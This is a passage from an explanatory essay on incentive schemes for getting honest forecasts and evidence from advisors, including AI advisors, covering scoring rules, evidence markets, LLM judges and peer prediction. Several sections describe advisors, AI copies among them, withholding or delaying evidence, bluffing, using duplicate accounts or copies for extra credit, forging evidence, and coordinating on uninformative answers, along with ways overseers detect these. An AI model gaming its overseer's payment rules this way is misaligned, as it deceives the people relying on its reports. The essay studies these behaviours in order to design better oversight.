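An advisor with only one turn has no later profit to protect, so it does best by forecasting honestly. But if advisors can choose when to take that turn, they may delay again. Chen and colleagues show that an advisor with this choice will go first if the advisors' evidence is independent given the outcome, and second if the evidence is unconditionally independent.

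A fixed order prevents this, but it doesn't pay the first coin-holder for showing her coin. If showing it costs $10, she takes her turn and shows nothing. The rule also excludes anything an advisor learns after reporting. The overseer must also be able to tell advisors apart, since someone with two accounts gets two turns. An AI system can get extra turns by running many copies of itself, although a copy that keeps no memory between turns can't save evidence for later.

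Ban describes a softer version in which advisors may report as often as they like but are paid only their lowest score. A second report can reduce their pay but not raise it, so they report once. They still have to work out the best time to report, and may do so before their last piece of evidence arrives.

The overseer can have both advisors submit their evidence under seal and then draw their order at random. Each advisor then has an even chance of counting as second and expects to earn $34.66, well above the $10. If the advisors learn the order before they report, drawing it at random makes no difference, because whoever goes first still earns nothing for a coin.

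### Paying less for later reports

Ban's preferred remedy still allows repeated turns but lowers the rate of pay with each report. Ban multiplies the new and old forecasts' scores by the rates that applied when each forecast was made, then subtracts the old result from the new one as usual.

Suppose the event is that both coins are heads, and the rate is $100 a point on Alice's first turn and $60 on Bob's. Alice still earns $21.58 if she shows her coin first. If she waits, her profit falls from $34.66 to $20.79 because she is replacing a forecast that Bob made at the lower rate. She now does better to show her coin first, as she would with any rate below about $62 on Bob's turn.

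Discounting can't stop Alice from waiting in the example where the coins must differ. Speaking first earns her nothing for her coin, while waiting earns her some fraction of $69.31, so waiting is better however small the fraction. Ban identifies this exception, in which discounting fails because one advisor's evidence and the outcome together determine the other's evidence exactly. In this example, if the event happened and Alice has heads, Bob must have tails.

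Chen and colleagues had proposed a simpler discount that applies the same rate to the new and old forecasts. Advisors may still bluff under this discount, but when two advisors have independent evidence, the forecast approaches the one based on all their evidence exponentially fast. Their proof also excludes cases where neither piece of evidence has any value on its own.

Discounting also penalises advisors who really do learn something late. If the rate falls by 40% with every report, the tenth report earns about $1 a point, and nobody will spend $10 documenting evidence for that. Ban suggests restoring the full rate at unannounced moments and discounting most steeply after major news, when many advisors have nearly the same information. The scheme also pays a little to anyone who merely repeats the current forecast. Ban advises leaving that flaw alone, because deducting the unearned amount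 turns the scheme back into the simpler discount and removes the guarantee of honesty.

### Sharing the final score

An overseer can instead reward every advisor using a proper score of the *final* forecast. If all the advisors disclose everything, that forecast will be the right probability given all the evidence. If Alice hides or distorts something while the others disclose everything, she can only reduce her expected reward. Full disclosure by everyone is therefore an equilibrium, as Ban proves.

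In the two-coin example, Alice gains $69.31 by showing her coin if Bob shows his, whoever goes first. If they report simultaneously, both staying silent can also be an equilibrium, as it can when advisors own shares in a project. Taking turns removes that risk because once Alice has shown her coin, Bob earns $69.31 by showing his. She can expect him to do it, so she has a reason to begin. But she has no reason to hurry, because she earns the same on any turn before the close.

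The scheme no longer ties pay to contribution. An advisor who knows nothing can join, repeat the current forecast and be paid as much as everyone else. Ban points out that refusing to pay for repeats would make matters worse, because uninformed advisors would then alter the forecast slightly to look informed. The total payment also grows with every advisor admitted.

Dividing one fixed reward among the advisors limits the total payment but weakens the incentive to do research. Reading the port records improves the expected final score by an amount worth $19.27 at $100 a point. An advisor who receives a tenth of that gains $1.93, so they won't read the records if that takes $10 worth of their time. Even at full pay, two advisors who could both read the same records may each leave the job to the other.

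Ban notes that Vincent Conitzer proposed a similar group reward in 2009, in which experts give their private information to an organiser who combines it. Ban objects that experts often don't know which part of their belief is private. Two analysts may not know that they relied on the same paper. Asking for the sources themselves partly answers this objection, since the organiser can see that both analysts cite the same paper.

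### Dividing the credit

The *Shapley value*, a rule from cooperative game theory, divides a joint reward by contribution. Each advisor receives the amount it adds on arrival, averaged over every possible order of arrival. This equals the advisor's expected reward under the sealed random order, but it doesn't depend on which order is drawn.

With the two coins, Alice adds nothing when she arrives first and $69.31 when she arrives second, so her value is half the total, $34.66. Bob's value is the same. The table adds a third advisor, Carol, who knows nothing.

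| Payment rule | Alice | Bob | Carol | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score, in the order Alice, Bob, Carol | $0 | $69.31 | $0 | $69.31 |
| Full final improvement to everyone | $69.31 | $69.31 | $69.31 | $207.94 |
| Equal split of the improvement | $23.10 | $23.10 | $23.10 | $69.31 |
| Shapley value | $34.66 | $34.66 | $0 | $69.31 |

Shapley credit also makes disclosure an equilibrium if the overseer interprets evidence correctly. Each term in Alice's average compares a forecast that uses her evidence with one that doesn't. She can influence only the first, and its expected score is highest when her evidence is true and complete. If Bob discloses his coin and Alice hides hers, she gives up $34.66.

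This requires the forecast the overseer would have made from each possible subset of the evidence, which means 1,024 forecasts for ten advisors. A person can't easily forget nine reports to judge the tenth alone, but a language model can read each subset with no memory of the others.

An advisor can increase her share of the credit by submitting the same evidence from a second account. If Alice and Bob have both read the same port records, each receives half of $19.27. If Alice adds a second account with the same records, her two accounts together receive two-thirds, or $12.85, although the overseer learns nothing new. So the overseer has to merge duplicate sources or verify identities before dividing the credit.

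Alice can also gain by waiting if the overseer pays after each round of reports. She can reveal her coin in a later round than Bob reveals his and collect the full $69.31. The overseer can remove this advantage by calculating the credit once, at the end, using the evidence from all rounds. This still gives Alice no reason to reveal her coin early, so an overseer who needs evidence by a certain date has to set a deadline.

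### Signs of delay

A designer can look for delay by averaging the improvement in log score at each turn over many questions with known outcomes. Chen and colleagues show that the expected improvement from a report equals how much it narrows the gap to the fully informed forecast. When advisors with overlapping evidence report promptly, the early reports should usually earn most, as with the two 80% readings, which earn $19.27 and then $12.65. Long stretches with no movement followed by a jump near the close suggest that advisors are waiting.

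Late jumps can also reflect late news, so the designer needs to know when the advisor obtained the evidence. For an AI advisor, the designer can check a log of the documents it opened. If it opened the port records on Monday and first mentioned them on Thursday, the evidence wasn't new by then. Without such a log, the designer can vary the closing date at random across similar questions. The closing date doesn't affect when news arrives, so if disclosures move with it, the advisor is timing them strategically.

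An individual advisor's reports can also suggest that it is delaying or withholding evidence. An advisor that repeatedly stays silent on the first turn, then makes a large, accurate change right after someone else's disclosure, may have been waiting for information that complements its own. One that moves the forecast one way and later reverses it, without citing anything learned in between, may have been bluffing. Either pattern can also occur by chance or because the advisor honestly reconsidered, so the designer should compare it with the same advisor's behaviour on questions where it has only one turn.

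## Paying for submitted evidence separately from the forecast

Most of the schemes so far reward evidence only for its effect on a forecast, so an advisor whose evidence leaves the forecast unchanged earns nothing for it. In June 2026, Hossain and colleagues proposed the evidence market, which also pays for the evidence itself. Advisors may submit a forecast, evidence or both, so someone who doesn't want to bet can still earn money by submitting documents. The market can also settle a question whose answer nobody will observe, by counting the evidence on each side.

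### How the payment works

An evidence market is a market scoring rule whose liquidity parameter, the rate of pay per point of log score, falls as good evidence accumulates. If the rate is *a*₀ before an advisor's submission and *a*₁ after it, the advisor receives

*a*₁ × ln *new* − *a*₀ × ln *old*

where *new* and *old* are again the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to what actually happened. Rearranging the formula separates it into two payments:

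*a*₀ × (ln *new* − ln *old*) + (*a*₀ − *a*₁) × (−ln *new*)

The part before the plus sign is the ordinary pay for changing the forecast. The rest is pay for evidence and is never negative. For an honest advisor, the average of −ln *new* is the entropy of the advisor's belief, which measures its remaining uncertainty. The expected evidence pay is therefore the fall in the rate times this entropy.

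Suppose the manufacturer's rate starts at $100 a point and the port records lower it to $90. An advisor who submits the records and leaves the forecast at 0.5 receives $6.93 whether or not the parts arrive. At a forecast of 0.95, the same submission earns 51 cents if they arrive and $29.96 if they don't, an average of $1.99 if the chance of arrival is 95%. An advisor who dislikes risk can therefore contribute evidence with no chance of losing money.

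The evidence payments don't raise the most the manufacturer can pay, which is still $69.31 when the starting forecast is 0.5, because they come out of what later forecasters could have earned. Once evidence has halved the rate, moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 earns $9.64 on average instead of $19.27.

Ban's discount for late reports has the same form, but the rate falls with every report, so an advisor earns a little even for repeating the current forecast. In an evidence market, only an advisor who submits good evidence can collect that money.

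Hossain and colleagues also describe an equivalent market with an automatic dealer that refunds an advisor for evidence without waiting for the outcome. Checking evidence takes time, so the dealer first charges each trader the most they could owe and returns the difference later. The two versions differ when an advisor submits evidence but doesn't trade. Under the scoring rule the forecast doesn't change, but the dealer's price does, because it depends on the rate as well as on the shares sold. For example, when the rate falls from $100 to $90, a price of 0.80 rises to 0.82, even if the evidence suggests that the parts will be late.

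### How much an advisor loses by hiding evidence

For questions with an observed outcome, Hossain and colleagues prove that giving an honest forecast and submitting all evidence is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is best whatever the other advisors do. This result is stronger than the deliberation mechanism's, which lets an advisor leave evidence out of its rationale without losing any reward. The proof assumes that advisors already hold their evidence and can submit it without expense or effort, and that adding evidence never lowers its measured quality. It also excludes advisors who are certain of the outcome.

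An advisor can lose very little by hiding evidence, but the paper examines this problem only in the case of certainty. The table shows the expected pay of an advisor whose evidence changes its belief from 0.5 to a new value and would lower the rate from $100 to $90.

| Belief after reading the evidence | Pay for the forecast alone | Extra pay for submitting the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $0 | $6.93 |
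| 0.80 | $19.27 | $5.00 |
| 0.95 | $49.46 | $1.99 |
| 0.99 | $63.71 | $0.56 |

The more decisive the evidence, the less an advisor earns by showing it. An advisor who moves from 0.5 to 0.99 gets $63.71 for the forecast and only 56 cents for the evidence, so a one-dollar bribe would be enough to keep the evidence hidden. Submitting the evidence first doesn't change the total of $64.27. The advisor then gets $6.93 for the evidence but only $57.34 for the forecast, which is paid at the lower rate.

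The cost of documenting evidence has the same effect as a bribe to withhold it. If documentation costs $10, an advisor whose forecast is 0.8 will do it only if the rate falls by at least $20. An advisor whose forecast is 0.99 would gain only $5.60 even if the rate fell from $100 to zero.

An overseer who wants decisive evidence could instead pay a flat fee for it. A $7 fee would outweigh the one-dollar bribe at any belief, but the $69.31 cap would no longer hold, so the overseer would need to limit the number of fees.

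### Advisors who trade more than once

The dominance result also applies only to a single trade. An advisor who will trade again has to consider what others will do with the evidence, as Alice does in the Alice-Bob-Alice game. Suppose the event is that two private coins both land heads, and each coin that an advisor shows lowers the rate by $10. Alice expects $25.05 if she shows her coin first ($21.58 for the forecast and $3.47 for the evidence), but $31.19 if she waits for Bob to show his.

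She therefore waits. By the time she reports, she is certain of the answer, so showing her coin earns her nothing extra. In this example, going first would pay more only if each coin lowered the rate by about $19 or more. If the event were instead that the coins *differ*, each coin would have to lower the rate by half of its original value.

### Settling a question with the submitted evidence

Some questions have no outcome to wait for. Hossain and colleagues' main example is which of several AI models is best at some task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and it supports every model that answers the question correctly. The market closes after a fixed number of pieces, *K*, and the winner depends on the share of the evidence that supports each model.

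Hossain and colleagues choose the winning model by lottery, because if the model with the most support always won, an advisor with a few pieces of evidence could sometimes decide the result by withholding them. A model supported by a share *θ* of the evidence gets a weight of exp(*θ*/*τ*), and its chance of winning is its weight divided by the sum of all the models' weights. This formula is a softmax with temperature *τ*. A higher temperature brings the models' chances closer together.

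Suppose models A and B are compared on 100 questions, each of which exactly one of them answers correctly. An advisor holds ten questions that favour B. If the advisor submits them, 45% of the questions favour A. If the advisor withholds them and others submit ten questions that favour A instead, 55% of the questions favour A.

| Rule | A's chance of winning with 45% of the evidence | With 55% | With 100% |
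|---|---|---|---|
| Most support wins | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Lottery, *τ* = 0.1 | 27% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| Lottery, *τ* = 1 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 73% |

Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on how much an advisor can change the models' chances of winning by withholding evidence. The changes, summed over all the models, are at most the advisor's share of the evidence divided by *τ*. If an advisor holds a tenth of the evidence and *τ* = 1, the total is at most 0.1, or five percentage points for each of two models. The overseer needs to know only the largest share any one advisor might hold.

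They use this to show that the overseer can limit how much an advisor's expected pay rises from withholding evidence to any amount, however small, by setting the temperature high enough. But a high temperature also makes the result nearly random. In the two-model example, at $100 a point, their formula guarantees that an advisor with a tenth of the evidence can expect to gain less than $1 by withholding it only once *τ* reaches about 42. At that temperature, a model supported by all the evidence wins just 50.6% of the time. The formula covers the worst case, so a lower temperature may be safe in practice.

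Hossain and colleagues reply that the overseer can ignore the lottery's result and count the evidence directly, as long as the lottery has encouraged advisors to submit all of it. That is reasonable, but the forecasts then predict little more than the outcome of a coin toss, and the market in effect becomes a way to pay fees for accepted evidence.

An advisor with an existing stake has another reason to withhold evidence, which the single-trade analysis leaves out. Suppose the advisor owns 200 shares that each pay $1 if A wins. At *τ* = 1, submitting the ten questions that favour B cuts the expected value of those shares by $10. If the questions lower the rate by $10, the advisor earns only about $6.90 for submitting them.

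### Measuring quality by how far a judge moves

Paying for evidence requires a measure of its quality. For comparisons between AI models, Hossain and colleagues suggest scoring each question by dividing the number of models that fail it by the number that pass it. With five models, a question that only one passes scores 4, and one that four pass scores 0.25. Questions that all pass or all fail score zero. This favours informative questions, but a question with a wrong answer key can also score 4 if just one model gives the same wrong answer as the key, so someone still has to check the key.

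For questions with an observed outcome, the measure is how far the evidence moves a judge, which here is a language model that reads the evidence and states a probability. If the judge moves from *p* to *p*′, the quality is

*p*′ ln(*p*′/*p*) + (1 − *p*′) ln((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*))

Port records that move the judge's estimate from 0.5 to 0.8 receive a quality score of 0.193. If the manufacturer cuts the rate by about $52 for each point of quality, the records lower the rate from $100 to $90. Hossain and colleagues expect a competent judge to ignore irrelevant or duplicate evidence and discount false evidence, so such evidence would earn little or nothing.

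Stronger evidence now lowers the rate further, but not enough to reward advisors for revealing it. Evidence that moves both the judge and the advisor to 0.99 scores 0.637 and cuts the rate by $33, yet the advisor still gains only $1.85 by submitting it.

Applying Hossain and colleagues' formula to simple cases reveals several other problems that they don't discuss. In one case, an event happens if two privately observed coins differ. Revealing the first coin leaves the judge's forecast at 0.5, so the coin scores zero and its owner earns nothing for it. The separate payment therefore fails in the same case as paying for changes in the forecast.

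Facts that point in opposite directions cause a more serious problem. Suppose one fact moves the judge from 0.5 to 0.8 and another moves it back to 0.5. They score 0.193 and 0.223 if submitted separately, for a total of 0.416, but 0 if submitted together. An advisor who has both facts and can make only one submission therefore scores higher by sending one and hiding the other, which contradicts the claim that complete disclosure is always best. The proof requires that adding evidence never lowers the score, and this measure can violate that condition when advisors choose what to put in one submission.

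Facts that point the same way, by contrast, earn less when submitted separately. If half of the port records would move the judge from 0.5 to 0.65 and the other half would then move the judge from 0.65 to 0.8, the two halves score a total of 0.100 when submitted separately and 0.193 when submitted together. Advisors can therefore raise their pay by bundling facts that agree and separating facts that conflict.

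The overseer could remove these opportunities by splitting every submission into single facts and averaging each fact's score over all the orders in which the judge might read the facts, as the Shapley value does. The two opposed facts would then score 0.208 each, however the advisor packaged them. The two coins would score 0.347 each once both had been submitted. The judge would have to do many more readings, and the overseer would have to wait until the end to pay.

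The measure also doesn't depend on whether the judge moved in the right direction. A forged unloading record that moves the judge from 0.5 to 0.8 earns the forger $6.93 even if the parts never arrive, provided the forger leaves the official forecast at 0.5. Under the deliberation mechanism, an advisor who moved the overseer's forecast to 0.8 would lose $91.63 in that case. So the feature that protects cautious advisors from losses also protects dishonest ones. Hossain and colleagues note that their model has no penalty for dubious evidence and suggest requiring a deposit.

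### How reliably language models judge evidence

An evidence market needs a judge that updates by the right amount on real evidence and isn't swayed by text that is false or merely persuasive. Tests from 2026 suggest that most language models fall well short of this, though some do much better than others.

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven models were good at rejecting false claims presented alone, but not those presented with fabricated evidence. The evidence raised the models' average belief in the claims by 93%. For the subtlest false claims, GPT-5's belief rating rose from 1.94 to 3.91 on a five-point scale. Having another model first look for signs of deceptive intent reduced the effect.

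Evidence can mislead a judge even when it isn't meant to deceive. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about medical images, charts and photographs. The judges rejected 42% of wrong answers when they saw only the answer, and about 30% when the answer came with an ordinary explanation. Explanations written with persuasion techniques were no more effective than ordinary ones. When judges had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", they accepted it more than a third of the time after seeing a plausible explanation, compared with 10% of the time after seeing empty filler.

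The explanations also made judges accept more *correct* answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. An overseer who checks only a judge's accuracy could miss the problem. Two of the newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although explanations misled Luna on a separate set of questions. The judges could check every answer against the image. A judge of private evidence often has nothing comparable to check against, so it may be easier to mislead.

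True statements can mislead judges too. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice that a document is out of date. The judges caught fewer problems when a true line in the record said that no replacement was on file, even though they had both documents in front of them. The paper also reviews earlier work in which judges moved towards scores they had been told to ignore, and other work in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer.

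A judge's assessment of evidence can depend on how well it is written as well as what it says. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that reasoning misled weak judges more easily than strong ones. Breaking up the reasoning with unrelated true statements made almost every judge more likely to reject the answer. An honest advisor whose evidence is poorly organised might therefore earn less than a fluent one with weaker evidence.

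*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the quality measure itself. Models read published biology results one at a time and, after each, gave the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could usually tell more likely hypotheses from less likely ones, but their probabilities were no more accurate than always answering 0.5.

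Every model tended to change its belief too much after each result. The worst, the open model Qwen3 answering without written reasoning, made changes about eight times too large. Overreaction would distort payments in an evidence market. If evidence justifies a move from 0.5 to 0.67 and the judge moves to 0.8, which is twice as far in log odds, the quality score is 3.4 times too high.

Igoe and colleagues also gave models matched pairs of results, one supporting a hypothesis and one opposing it. The weight of the pair should equal the sum of the separate weights, but for the untrained Qwen3 they differed by a factor of almost six in the odds. Training the same model with a proper scoring rule reduced that factor to below 1.3 and nearly eliminated the overreaction. An overseer with enough settled questions could train a judge the same way. However, in a field left out of the training, a related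 version of the judge stayed calibrated but lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones.

Conflicting evidence also causes trouble when judges have to give a verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four models 150 claims that annotators had labelled as having evidence on both sides. The models were instructed to answer "conflicting" in such cases, but they chose one side for 21% to 48% of the claims. When asked separately, two of the models recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases they had got wrong. Nobody has independently confirmed the labels, so some of the apparent errors may be labelling mistakes. The result still suggests that a judge given two opposed facts together might not stay at 0.5, although the earlier example assumed it would.

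Checking whether a document supports a claim is a narrower task, but judges make many mistakes there too. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) scored them with F1, which combines the share of supported claims a judge finds with the share of its "supported" verdicts that are correct. The models scored between 0.65 and 0.75 out of a possible 1, with no statistically clear winner, on a test that deliberately included few supported claims. They scored higher, from 0.70 to 0.91, at judging whether a source was relevant.

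### Disputes backed by a deposit

When the submitted evidence decides the answer, Hossain and colleagues add a way to challenge the judge. The judge is a language model that accepts or rejects each piece of evidence and gives its reasons. Other traders don't vote on evidence because they have money at stake in the result. After the judge rules, anyone may bid for the right to object, and the highest bidder puts down a deposit and writes a counter-argument. The judge then reads the whole exchange and decides again. If it reverses its decision, the objector gets the deposit back with a small reward. Otherwise, the objector loses the deposit.

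If the reward is small and the deposit is large, many errors will go unchallenged. With a $50 deposit and a $10 reward, an objector can expect to profit only if the chance of success is above 83%. A larger reward would bring more objections, including bad ones.

Hossain and colleagues argue that traders without real information won't object because they can't expect to gain. This depends on the judge standing by its correct rulings. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025), eight models from that period abandoned their correct answers 45% of the time on average when a user replied with a full argument for a different answer. If objections to correct rulings succeeded that often, an objector who put down the $50 deposit would expect a profit whenever a reversal raised the value of their shares by more than about $51.

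The models did better as neutral judges, giving up correct answers about 31% of the time when they saw both answers side by side instead of receiving one as a challenge. An overseer can therefore send each dispute to a fresh copy of the judge, which sees both arguments without being told which one won before. In the proposal, by contrast, the judge reviews its own earlier ruling.

Real markets already use deposits to settle disputes, though mostly with human voters. Polymarket relies on UMA, where someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit. If anyone objects, holders of UMA's tokens vote. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, had models with web search decide 259 disputed markets using only information from before the vote. The three best models agreed with the final ruling 88% to 90% of the time.

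An answer can match the vote and still be wrong. In one market with over $200 million in trading, on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit, traders kept arguing about the answer after the vote. The models were also looking for public information about public events, and may do worse with documents that only one trader has.

AI systems have begun to settle markets without a vote. In April 2026, Gensyn, which employs two of the evidence market's designers, launched Delphi, a platform on which AI determines the outcomes. Accuracy varies by subject. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites a Chainlink Labs test in which a single language model was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84% to 85% of those on politics and cryptocurrency.

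## Paying advisors when the true answer is never observed

Some answers can't be scored against an outcome in time to pay the advisor. The manufacturer will never learn how a supplier it rejected would have performed, and the outcome of a forecast for 2060 will come too late. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, adds cases where the outcome makes the payment worthless. If a firm asks an advisor whether it will go bankrupt, the advisor can't expect the firm to pay after a bankruptcy, so it does best to report zero risk.

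*Peer prediction* pays an advisor for how well its report predicts another advisor's report, so nobody has to know the truth. It works because advisors who examine the same thing tend to notice related details. But it can pay only for what the advisors' information has in common, so it is poorly suited to eliciting evidence that only one of them has.

### Scoring one advisor against another

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). Suppose the manufacturer wants to know whether a supplier's factory is sound, but will never find out for certain. The manufacturer initially thinks the factory is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and sends two advisors to inspect it separately. Each gets the right impression 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04,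 so their impressions match with probability 0.68.

Each advisor reports only "sound" or "unsound". The manufacturer converts a report of "sound" into a forecast that the other advisor will also say "sound" with probability 0.68, and does the same for "unsound". It then pays the log score of that forecast. If the second advisor is honest, the first expects

- 0.68 ln 0.68 + 0.32 ln 0.32 = −0.627 for telling the truth
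- 0.68 ln 0.32 + 0.32 ln 0.68 = −0.898 for lying

If each point pays $100, lying costs an advisor $27.14 on average. Skipping the inspection and guessing costs $13.57, so inspecting is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Honesty is an equilibrium, but it is an advisor's best choice only if the other advisor is honest too. Under an ordinary scoring rule, honesty is best whatever anyone else does.

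The manufacturer also has to know the starting odds and the 80% accuracy to work out the 0.68. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes this requirement as a major obstacle to using peer prediction in practice. Two lines of research have tried to remove the requirement.

One approach began with *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (Prelec, 2004). Each advisor gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. An answer earns the log of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Advisors also earn a score for the accuracy of their predictions.

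Suppose a large panel inspects the factory. Members with a good impression predict that 68% of the panel will say "sound", and members with a bad one predict 32%. If the factory is sound, 80% say so, while the predicted share is only 58%. Members who say "sound" then earn ln(0.80/0.58) = 0.31, and those who say "unsound" earn −0.62. A member with a good impression believes there is a 0.8 chance that the factory is sound, so she expects to earn 0.13 by answering honestly and −0.43 by lying. The rule works because having an impression gives a member reason to think that it is more common than others expect.

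The manufacturer no longer needs to know the starting odds, but the advisors still have to agree on them. The original version also needs a very large panel, though Lehmann notes that later versions work with as few as two people.

The other approach asks advisors many similar questions and uses the pattern of their answers. *Correlated agreement* (Shnayder and colleagues, 2016) pays 1 when two advisors agree on the same question, minus the rate at which their answers to different questions would match. Honest inspectors earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. Two advisors who call every factory sound earn nothing, because their answers always match, on different questions as well as on the same one.

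A more general version pays for the *mutual information* between two sets of reports, which is how much seeing one improves the expected log score of a prediction of the other. In this example it is 0.693 − 0.627 = 0.066. Kong and Schoenebeck use the fact that no processing of a report can raise its mutual information with a peer's report. An advisor therefore can't gain by dropping details, adding noise or relabelling answers, but it also loses nothing by consistently swapping "sound" and "unsound". The overseer needs enough questions to estimate how the reports vary together, which is practical for short lists of possible answers but not for paragraphs of text.

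### What an advisor loses by hiding evidence

In some of these schemes, the advisor forecasts what its peers will report. It can hide the evidence behind that forecast without reducing its payment, as it can under an ordinary scoring rule.

If the advisor reports its observation itself, leaving out detail can reduce its pay. Suppose the advisor reads the maintenance logs in half of all inspections and is then right 95% of the time. In the other half it is right 65% of the time, so its average is 80%. If it says whether it read the logs, the manufacturer can predict a matching verdict with probability 0.77 when it did and 0.59 when it didn't, instead of always using 0.68. This raises the advisor's expected score from −0.627 to −0.608.

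At $100 a point, hiding that detail therefore costs the advisor $1.88. If documenting it takes $10 worth of time, the manufacturer would have to pay about $530 a point to cover that time.

The advisor loses even this small amount only because the detail helps to predict the other advisor's report. Suppose one advisor learns that the factory's lease runs out in March, and nothing the other could report is related to the lease. The manufacturer would want to know, but the advisor earns nothing for revealing it. Peer prediction also pays nothing for the two private coins, since neither helps to predict the other, whereas a market scoring rule pays whoever reveals the second coin.

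Private evidence can also make an honest report pay less than a false one. Suppose a former employee tells the first advisor that the factory is unsound, and that its managers stage their inspections so well that the other advisor has an 80% chance of reporting "sound". Under the original rule, the first advisor expects −0.989 for reporting "unsound" and −0.536 for reporting "sound", so telling the truth costs it $45.23.

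This problem is plainest in *output agreement* schemes, which pay only for matching answers. In Lehmann's example, two players earn money if they label a picture the same way. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

Kong and Schoenebeck give the example of asking which American state is closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but most people guess Florida, and an expert who expects this may say Florida too. They propose asking the expert for both an answer and a prediction of what less informed people will say, then paying more for the better information. This assumes that experts know what non-experts believe, which seems reasonable in this example. But the payment still depends on comparing reports, so an advisor earns nothing for a fact that no other advisor knows.

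### Agreeing without looking

Every peer prediction scheme also has equilibria in which nobody reports anything useful. If the other advisor's report doesn't depend on what it saw, you have no reason to base yours on what you saw. The table compares honest inspection with two ways of avoiding the work. In the last row, both advisors say "sound" whenever the lobby is freshly painted. Half of all factories have freshly painted lobbies, and the paint has nothing to do with the factory's condition. Each column has its own scale.

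| What both advisors do | Original peer prediction | Correlated agreement | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect and report honestly | −0.627 | 0.18 | 0.066 |
| Always say "sound" | −0.386 | 0 | 0 |
| Go by the lobby | −0.386 | 0.50 | 0.693 |

Under the original scheme, always saying "sound" pays better than honesty and takes no effort. Lehmann reviews a 2014 experiment in which Gao, Mao and colleagues had online workers play a very simple peer prediction game over many rounds. The players soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while a control group on fixed pay was more truthful. The setup favoured coordination, because players could practise together and the truth took no effort to find, but the experiment shows that people can reach the rival equilibria in practice.

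Correlated agreement and mutual information remove the reward for constant answers, but they make the painted lobby more profitable than an inspection. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem is general. They consider advisors who can either put in effort to learn something useful or glance at a shared cue without effort. When the overseer sees only their reports and doesn't know in advance how the useful signals are distributed, no payment rule can guarantee that honesty pays every advisor at least as much as any other equilibrium. The overseer can't tell from the reports which signal it is paying for.

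This result matters a great deal for a panel of copies of one AI model. The copies have the same training, habits and blind spots, so even without communicating or intending to collude, they will often give the same answer for reasons unrelated to any document they have read. Two copies that never opened the factory's records could agree more often, and so earn more, than two that carefully read different parts of them.

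If the overseer can identify the cue, it can pay only for what a report adds to a prediction already based on that cue. Advisors who base their reports on the lobby then earn nothing, while honest inspectors still earn 0.066. If the advisors are copies of a model, the overseer could ask another copy the same question without giving it any private documents, and use its answer as the baseline. That would remove much of what the copies have in common, but not any shared mistakes in how they read the documents.

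### Checking a few reports against a trusted source

Gao and colleagues recommend that the overseer have a trusted source check some of the answers instead. In their setting, students in a large class grade each other's essays, and teaching assistants can regrade a few. If an assistant regrades an essay, the student who graded it earns a reward for agreeing with the assistant. Otherwise, the student receives a fixed reward. The grades other students give don't affect this reward, so honesty can be a dominant strategy. Gao and colleagues report that a system of this kind worked well over three years of a large course.

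Gao and colleagues show that, for every suitable peer prediction scheme they know of, an overseer who uses peer prediction for unchecked reports has to check *more* reports than one who pays a fixed amount for them. Suppose an inspection costs an advisor $10, a trusted inspector is also right 80% of the time, and matching the trusted inspector pays $200. An advisor who inspects matches 68% of the time and one who goes by the lobby matches 50% of the time, so inspecting adds an average of $36 to the pay for a checked report. With fixed pay for unchecked reports, the manufacturer has to check only 28% of reports to make the inspection worthwhile.

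If the manufacturer instead pays for unchecked reports by correlated agreement, at $200 per unit, an advisor who follows the lobby earns $100 per report and an honest inspector earns $36. The manufacturer then has to check 74% of reports before honest inspection pays as much as everyone following the lobby.

An overseer that can make occasional checks can check the advisor's evidence as well as its conclusions. For example, a trusted reviewer who reads the same maintenance logs as the advisor can see what the advisor's report left out, even if no other advisor has read them. But the reviewer must have access to the advisor's sources.

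### Using a language model to predict the other report

Peer prediction requires an estimate of how likely one report is given another. There used to be no workable way to get this estimate for free text, but language models are built to estimate the probability of text. Lu and colleagues were the first to use one this way. They point out that, paradoxically, the model makes written reviews easier to score than ratings, even though reviews are far more complex, because it already roughly captures which statements go together.

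The first scheme pays a reviewer according to how much the review helps a language model predict another review of the same item. The second pays for how much more the review helps than a synopsis, such as a paper's abstract, so that reviewers aren't paid for what they could learn by skimming it. In both schemes, a model first summarises and rephrases every review so that reviewers aren't paid for having similar writing styles.

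Lu and colleagues tested both schemes on reviews from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and also tested the first on customer reviews from Yelp. Removing information from reviews in three ways significantly lowered their scores under the first scheme on both datasets. Replacing a human review of a conference paper with one by GPT-4 lowered the expected score, and replacing it with one by GPT-3.5 lowered the score further. The second scheme penalised the AI reviews more heavily.

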